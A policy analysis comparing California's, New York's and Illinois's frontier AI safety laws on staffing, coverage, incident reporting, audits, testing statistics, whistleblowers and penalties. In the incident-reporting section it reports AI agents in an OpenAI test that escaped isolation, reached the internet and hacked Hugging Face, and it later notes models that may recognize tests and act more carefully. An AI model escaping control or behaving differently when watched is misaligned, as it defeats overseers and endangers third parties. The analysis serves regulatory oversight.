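The California Privacy Protection Agency's estimate of savings includes what employers save but not what applicants lose. When a state excuses an employer from explaining a rejection, the employer saves money, but an applicant whose record contains an error may lose a job without learning why.

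Once Colorado's act is in force, the state attorney general's office could ask a random sample of 200 firms how many hours they spent on notices, corrections and reviews in 2027, and how many decisions they changed as a result. Dividing the cost of those hours by the number of changed decisions would give legislators an average cost per changed decision, which neither state had when it cut back its rules.

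## Applying the same tasks to frontier developers

Colorado's attorney general has to supervise every business in the state that uses software to help make certain decisions about people. Officials in California, New York and Illinois have far fewer companies to supervise under their states' frontier AI laws, which apply only to developers of the most capable general-purpose models.

### Three closely related laws

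The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has been in force since January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including the developer's later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains or starts to train such a model is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is classed as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

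SB 53 is about catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

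A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it tests for dangerous capabilities, what precautions it takes, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects the model from theft. It must follow the framework, review it every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally.

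Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that New York now requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California and defines catastrophic risk the same way. But New York sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and requires large developers to register with the state, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported.

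Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies yearly independent audits as the main difference from the other two laws. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general will share oversight and enforcement, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The deadline for incident reports is 72 hours, according to anintent's *Illinois SB 315 frontier AI audits*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three laws effectively set a national standard because developers will offer their models in all three states.

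| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year for large developers |
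| Maximum penalty in a suit by the attorney general | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Set by the act |
| Agencies | Office of Emergency Services; attorney general | Department of Financial Services; attorney general | Emergency Management Agency; attorney general |

*Sources: California Legislature; EconoTimes; Davis Wright Tremaine; Crowell & Moring; anintent*

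### The people who will read the reports

California's Office of Emergency Services mainly handles disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. For 2026–27, the governor proposed giving the office two positions and $618,000 to receive incident reports and risk summaries under SB 53, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). The attorney general's department would get eight positions and $2.2 million. In March, committee staff recommended leaving both requests open, so the final figures may differ.

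An August 2025 estimate in the California Legislature's *SB 53* described the eight positions as attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries, supported by outside consultants. It was based on an earlier version of the bill. The list includes no one whose main job would be to evaluate AI models, so the consultants may have to do the most technical work.

Ten employees is still generous staffing for a handful of developers, compared with the 0.4 of an employee Colorado funded for its new act. If eight companies qualified as large frontier developers, California would have more than one employee for each.

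New York has divided the work between two offices. The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), in the Department of Financial Services, opened its registration portal on November 10, 2026. The office will also receive incident reports and can impose penalties for certain disclosure violations. A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency (ASSET) Unit to sue developers that break the law.

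ASSET will also handle privacy, cybersecurity, scams, chatbots that respond badly to suicidal users, and harmful intimate images, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). These problems produce many more victims and complaints than frontier development does, and could take up most of the unit's time. The unit was still hiring in mid-November, and it is unclear how many people either office will have.

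DIGIT has a more secure source of money than New York City's consumer department, which has to compete with other agencies for its budget. Large developers must pay for DIGIT's oversight of them. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* describes the charge as a pro rata assessment. If the office cost $3 million a year and six developers shared the bill equally, each would pay $500,000, or at most 0.1 percent of its revenue.

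### Deciding who is covered

Null compliance should be a much smaller problem under the frontier laws. They cover a company based on its revenue and how it trained its models, so it can't avoid them by telling staff to give a score less weight. New York will also have a register, and an official who knows the industry would notice if a company were missing from it.

But a threshold that is easy to check can still cover the wrong companies. After Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill in 2024, he convened a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. The group warned that thresholds based on company size could miss small firms with risky models, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and could also cover large companies in other industries that were only experimenting with AI.

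The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) records that the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups used this warning to oppose SB 53 unless it was amended. Their objection suits large companies that don't want to bear costs their smaller rivals avoid, but they are right that revenue is a poor indicator of how dangerous a model is.

The computing threshold is more closely related to the risk, but it can go out of date. Suppose better methods halve the computing power needed for a given capability each year. A model that takes 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations today would take 2 × 10²⁵ in three years, so its developer would no longer be covered even though the model was just as capable. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027. Only the legislature can adopt them, because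 lawmakers removed a clause that would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation.

SB 53 also leaves a gap when one company modifies another's model. A company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold. A company that downloads a frontier model and removes its safeguards with a little extra training therefore doesn't seem to qualify. The trade groups wanted the law to state that the original developer isn't responsible for substantially modified versions either. That would be fair to the original developer, but it could leave nobody with duties for the modified model, much as Local Law 144 puts no duties on hiring vendors.

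California requires smaller frontier developers to report incidents, but the act's civil penalty applies only to large developers. Legislators could extend the penalty for unreported incidents to every frontier developer. This would add almost no cost for companies that have no incidents to report.

### What the state learns

Colorado's notices and explanations help individuals challenge decisions about themselves. A frontier framework affects the public as a whole, so those individual rights don't carry over. Trade secrets are disputed in both settings, and California's solution resembles Colorado's for insurers. California exempts incident reports and internal risk summaries from its public records act. Developers can also redact documents they publish, but they must generally describe what they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

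The paperwork is manageable with so few companies. Suppose each of eight large developers publishes one framework, four model reports and sends four internal risk summaries a year. That makes 72 documents. At ten hours each, an official would need 720 hours to read them all, which is less than half a working year.

The documents could still be uninformative, because SB 53 doesn't set standards for the precautions a framework must contain. A company might promise "appropriate safeguards" for dangerous models, or it might promise not to release a model that completes more than 20 of 50 specified hacking tasks until outside testers have approved its safeguards. The specific promise is much more useful to a regulator, but it is much easier to break and breaking it can lead to a penalty, so cautious lawyers will prefer the vague one.

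New York may be able to fix this by requiring thresholds that an outsider can check. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the state's new office can make rules.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, supported SB 53 and said the law would formalize what many frontier developers already did. It argued that competition could otherwise push companies to weaken their safety and disclosure programs. If so, the law would be useful even if it required little that was new, because companies couldn't quietly drop practices they already have.

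A more serious problem is deciding what counts as an incident. Narayan (2026) points out in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that developers often use more advanced models internally than they release, sometimes with fewer safeguards. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well a group of AI agents could hack. Most were copies of an unreleased research model, and OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally block dangerous cyber activity. The agents were supposed to stay isolated from each other, but they found a way to communicate, gained access to the internet and together hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

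SB 53 may not require a developer to report a similar event. Most of the act's reporting categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception covers a model that materially increases catastrophic risk by deceiving its developer to get around controls, but it excludes evaluations designed to elicit such behavior. OpenAI's evaluation was designed to test hacking, not deception, so the exclusion may not apply, but finding an unexpected way to communicate may not count as deception in the first place.

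Legislators narrowed some of these categories to incidents that caused actual harm. That was probably a mistake, because catastrophes are rare and near misses may be the best evidence regulators get before one happens.

The deadlines also differ. Suppose that at 9 a.m. on March 1, 2027, a developer finds strong evidence that thieves stole a model and used it to injure people. New York's 72-hour deadline starts once the company has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, so it must report by 9 a.m. on March 4. In California, it would have 15 days, until March 16, if there was no imminent danger. The trade groups complained that a company might not know all the facts by then, but SB 53 lets it file an amended report.

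### Examining a company that needs no license

New York's Department of Financial Services already examines insurers. DIGIT reports to the department's superintendent, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, so the same official will oversee both insurers and frontier developers.

The department has learned to supervise a new technology before. It has built what it calls one of the largest virtual currency regulatory teams in the world, according to Insurance Journal's *New York Financial Services Regulator Harris to Depart* (2025). An earlier Insurance Journal article (2025) reported that the department hired or promoted more than 1,000 people over three years, including its first class of trainee examiners since 2018.

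But insurers and virtual currency companies need a license to operate in New York, while a frontier developer only has to register. A licensed company usually answers an examiner's questions because the department can restrict its business. If a frontier developer gives an incomplete answer, DIGIT's only options may be to seek a penalty or ask the attorney general to sue.

California's emergency office has even less power. SB 53 requires it to review incident reports but doesn't authorize it to inspect a company, interview engineers or demand test data. The attorney general would have to use general investigative powers, as New York City's consumer department does.

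Examiners can still borrow the insurance method of following one event through a company's records. An official could ask for the most recent case in which a risk assessment delayed a release, then request the test results, the emails about them and the name of the person who decided. Because there are only a few developers, the same official could do this at every company each year and learn what a good answer looks like, which an official overseeing several hundred insurers can't do.

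The work is also harder because a frontier model can do thousands of jobs, whereas an insurer's pricing model does one, and the insurer's claims data show whether it does that job well. The riskiest version of a frontier model may be one that nobody outside the company has used.

### A thousand clean trials

A hiring audit can compare thousands of real outcomes, enough to detect even a small gap between groups. A safety test for a catastrophe that may never have happened has to rely on trials instead.

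Suppose an auditor tries 1,000 times to get a frontier model to help with a biological weapon, and the model never helps. If the model's true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 percent. It is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

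If a model passes 1,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.3 percent. A model that fails three times in every 1,000 attempts would still have about a one-in-20 chance of passing the whole test. If people made 10,000 attempts a year, about 30 would succeed at that rate. The auditor would need 30,000 trials without a failure to lower the bound to one in 10,000, which would still allow one success a year.

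Even this calculation is too optimistic, because real use can differ from the trials in several ways:

- **The trials may not be independent.** If the 1,000 prompts are variations on 50 basic approaches, they may be worth little more than 50 trials, for which the upper bound is about 6 percent.
- **Attackers keep trying.** At a failure rate of 0.3 percent, someone who makes 500 independent attempts has about a 78 percent chance of succeeding at least once.
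- **The product changes.** A developer may give the model new tools, more computing power or permission to act without approval.
- **The model may recognize a test.** It could then behave more carefully than it would in real use.
- **Models can interact.** Testing OpenAI's agents one at a time would not have shown what they could do together.

Testing is still useful, because an auditor can measure capabilities much more easily than the chance of a catastrophe. If a model completes 60 of 100 hacking tasks and its predecessor completed 20, the difference is obvious and the developer needs better safeguards. An auditor can also test the safeguards directly, for example by running 200 known attacks against a monitoring system and counting how many it catches. An employer could similarly check its human reviewers by planting errors in old applications. These tests produce many successes and failures,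 as hiring does. They can show that a precaution is weak, but not that a disaster is sufficiently unlikely.

From 2028, Illinois will leave at least part of this work to independent auditors. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, quoted by anintent, said "the AI companies grade their own homework". Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audits as a shift from self-reporting to independent verification.

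These auditors should get information more easily than New York City's did, because a frontier developer holds the data and has a legal duty to provide it. Hiring vendors often held the data but had no such duty. According to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the act sets requirements for access to information and for publishing the results.

Auditors' independence may be harder to protect. The developer hires the auditor, as employers do in New York City, but auditors have far fewer possible clients. An auditor that works for four developers could lose a quarter of its business by writing one harsh report. The people best qualified to test frontier models may also have worked for the companies that make them. Having the state assign auditors would help, and would be much simpler for eight developers than for thousands of employers.

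An earlier version of SB 53 would have required audits starting in 2030, but legislators dropped the requirement. In September 2026, Newsom ordered officials to speed up work on a new system of independent safety audits for AI models, according to StateScoop.

### Employees who know

New York City has received very few complaints about hiring software, largely because applicants don't know that employers use it. A frontier developer's employees are much better informed, and may know that the company skipped a promised test or left a bad result out of a published risk summary.

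In September, James asked AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through her office's secure portal, where they can remain anonymous (*New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices*, 2026). California forbids frontier developers from retaliating against employees who manage the risk of critical safety incidents for reporting a violation or a specific and substantial danger. Large developers must also have an anonymous internal reporting channel and give whoever makes a report monthly updates on the investigation.

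Suppose 40 employees know about a violation and each independently has a 5 percent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is about 87 percent. If only three employees know, it falls to 14 percent. The chances aren't independent in practice, because colleagues may share a fear of being fired or own stock in the company. Even so, employees who know about a violation are a far better source of information than applicants who have never heard of the software that rejected them.

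California removed contractors from these protections before passing the bill, although outside testers may be among the first to see a dangerous result. Employees whose jobs don't involve critical safety risks have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. The trade groups argued that the general law was enough for everyone and that "specific and substantial danger" was too subjective. The danger standard is worth having even if it is somewhat ambiguous, because a company can create a serious risk without breaking any law.

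Officials can also check every developer's website themselves in an afternoon. They would find which developers haven't published a framework, but not whether the published ones contain false statements.

### A million dollars

A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2 percent of a large frontier developer's annual revenue, or less than 18 hours of revenue, because a company must have earned more than $500 million in a year to qualify as one. For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, the penalty would equal about 53 minutes of revenue.

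New York City's penalties are smaller in dollars but can be larger as a share of a firm's revenue. The maximum penalty for using an unaudited hiring tool is $546,500 a year, about 2 percent of revenue for an employer that takes in $28 million. To take the same share from even the smallest company that counts as a large frontier developer, California would need to prove about ten violations and win the maximum penalty for each.

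Both states' bills originally had higher maximum penalties. Legislators reduced the maximum in SB 53 from $10 million. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reported that the original RAISE Act allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* puts the penalty for not filing a required disclosure at $1,000 a day. If that is right, a frontier developer could pay less per day for failing to file than a Manhattan shop could for using an unaudited résumé scorer.

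Suppose a developer's framework promises a two-week risk assessment before each release, and a new model would earn an extra $5 million a week. By skipping the assessment, the developer would release the model two weeks sooner and earn an extra $10 million. Even if the state were certain to find out, a single $1 million penalty would leave the developer $9 million ahead. The attorney general might count several violations, but SB 53, like Local Law 144, doesn't define what counts as one violation.

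The trade groups called a $1 million penalty excessive for a possible paperwork error and asked for at least 60 days to fix violations. Their fear seems exaggerated because the penalty has to depend on the severity of the violation. It would be reasonable to give developers a chance to correct a late web page, but not to give them 60 days to report a dangerous incident.

Besides any financial penalty, a lawsuit would damage a developer's reputation with customers and could reveal embarrassing documents. These harms may matter more to a frontier developer than the penalty does, since its customers include banks and governments.

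There is little public evidence yet on whether any of this works. It is unclear whether California's attorney general has opened any investigation under SB 53. The reports are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how many the state has received. Starting in January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymized information about incidents each year, and the attorney general must do the same for employee reports.

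### How far the comparison holds

Much of Local Law 144's failure came from the law's design and budget. The city gave its consumer department the unusually difficult job of finding unreported uses of software among thousands of employers, under a law whose coverage depended on what recruiters were thinking. The department did much better against DoorDash, where it had good data and a clear rule. The failure is therefore weak evidence that state and local agencies can't regulate AI, or that a funded office with a list of eight companies would fail.

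More worryingly, the city Comptroller's auditors found far more potential violations than the department did among companies that had already published their audits. The department therefore had trouble judging technical documents, and judging such documents is most of what frontier regulators will do. Having few companies to oversee gives officials more time for each document, but they still need to know what to look for.

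The insurance record is also less encouraging than it first appears. Colorado has power over insurers' licenses but still has no rule on how they should test their models. Regulators of frontier AI have less power over developers and a harder testing problem.

Narayan proposes that states share confidential frontier safety reports through an existing platform for financial regulators, which he argues would need no new legislation. This seems sensible whether or not insurance examinations are a good model for AI. If a developer reports an incident to New York within 72 hours, California could learn of it 12 days before its own reporting deadline.

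The California working group warned that company size, a familiar way to decide which firms a rule should cover, fits AI badly. That supports more caution. Anthropic's letter also praised SB 53 for requiring disclosure instead of "prescriptive technical mandates". That argument would count against copying something like Colorado's draft insurance test, which fixed thresholds in advance. The argument is persuasive while nobody agrees on the right tests, but it gets weaker as the tests improve.

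Illinois should provide better evidence than hiring or insurance can. Once its auditors have examined the large developers, officials can compare their findings with the risk summaries the same companies published in California. If the auditors keep finding serious problems that the summaries left out, disclosure alone isn't enough. If they find almost none, officials will need to check whether the developers were careful or the auditors were lenient, perhaps by having a second team repeat a few audits.
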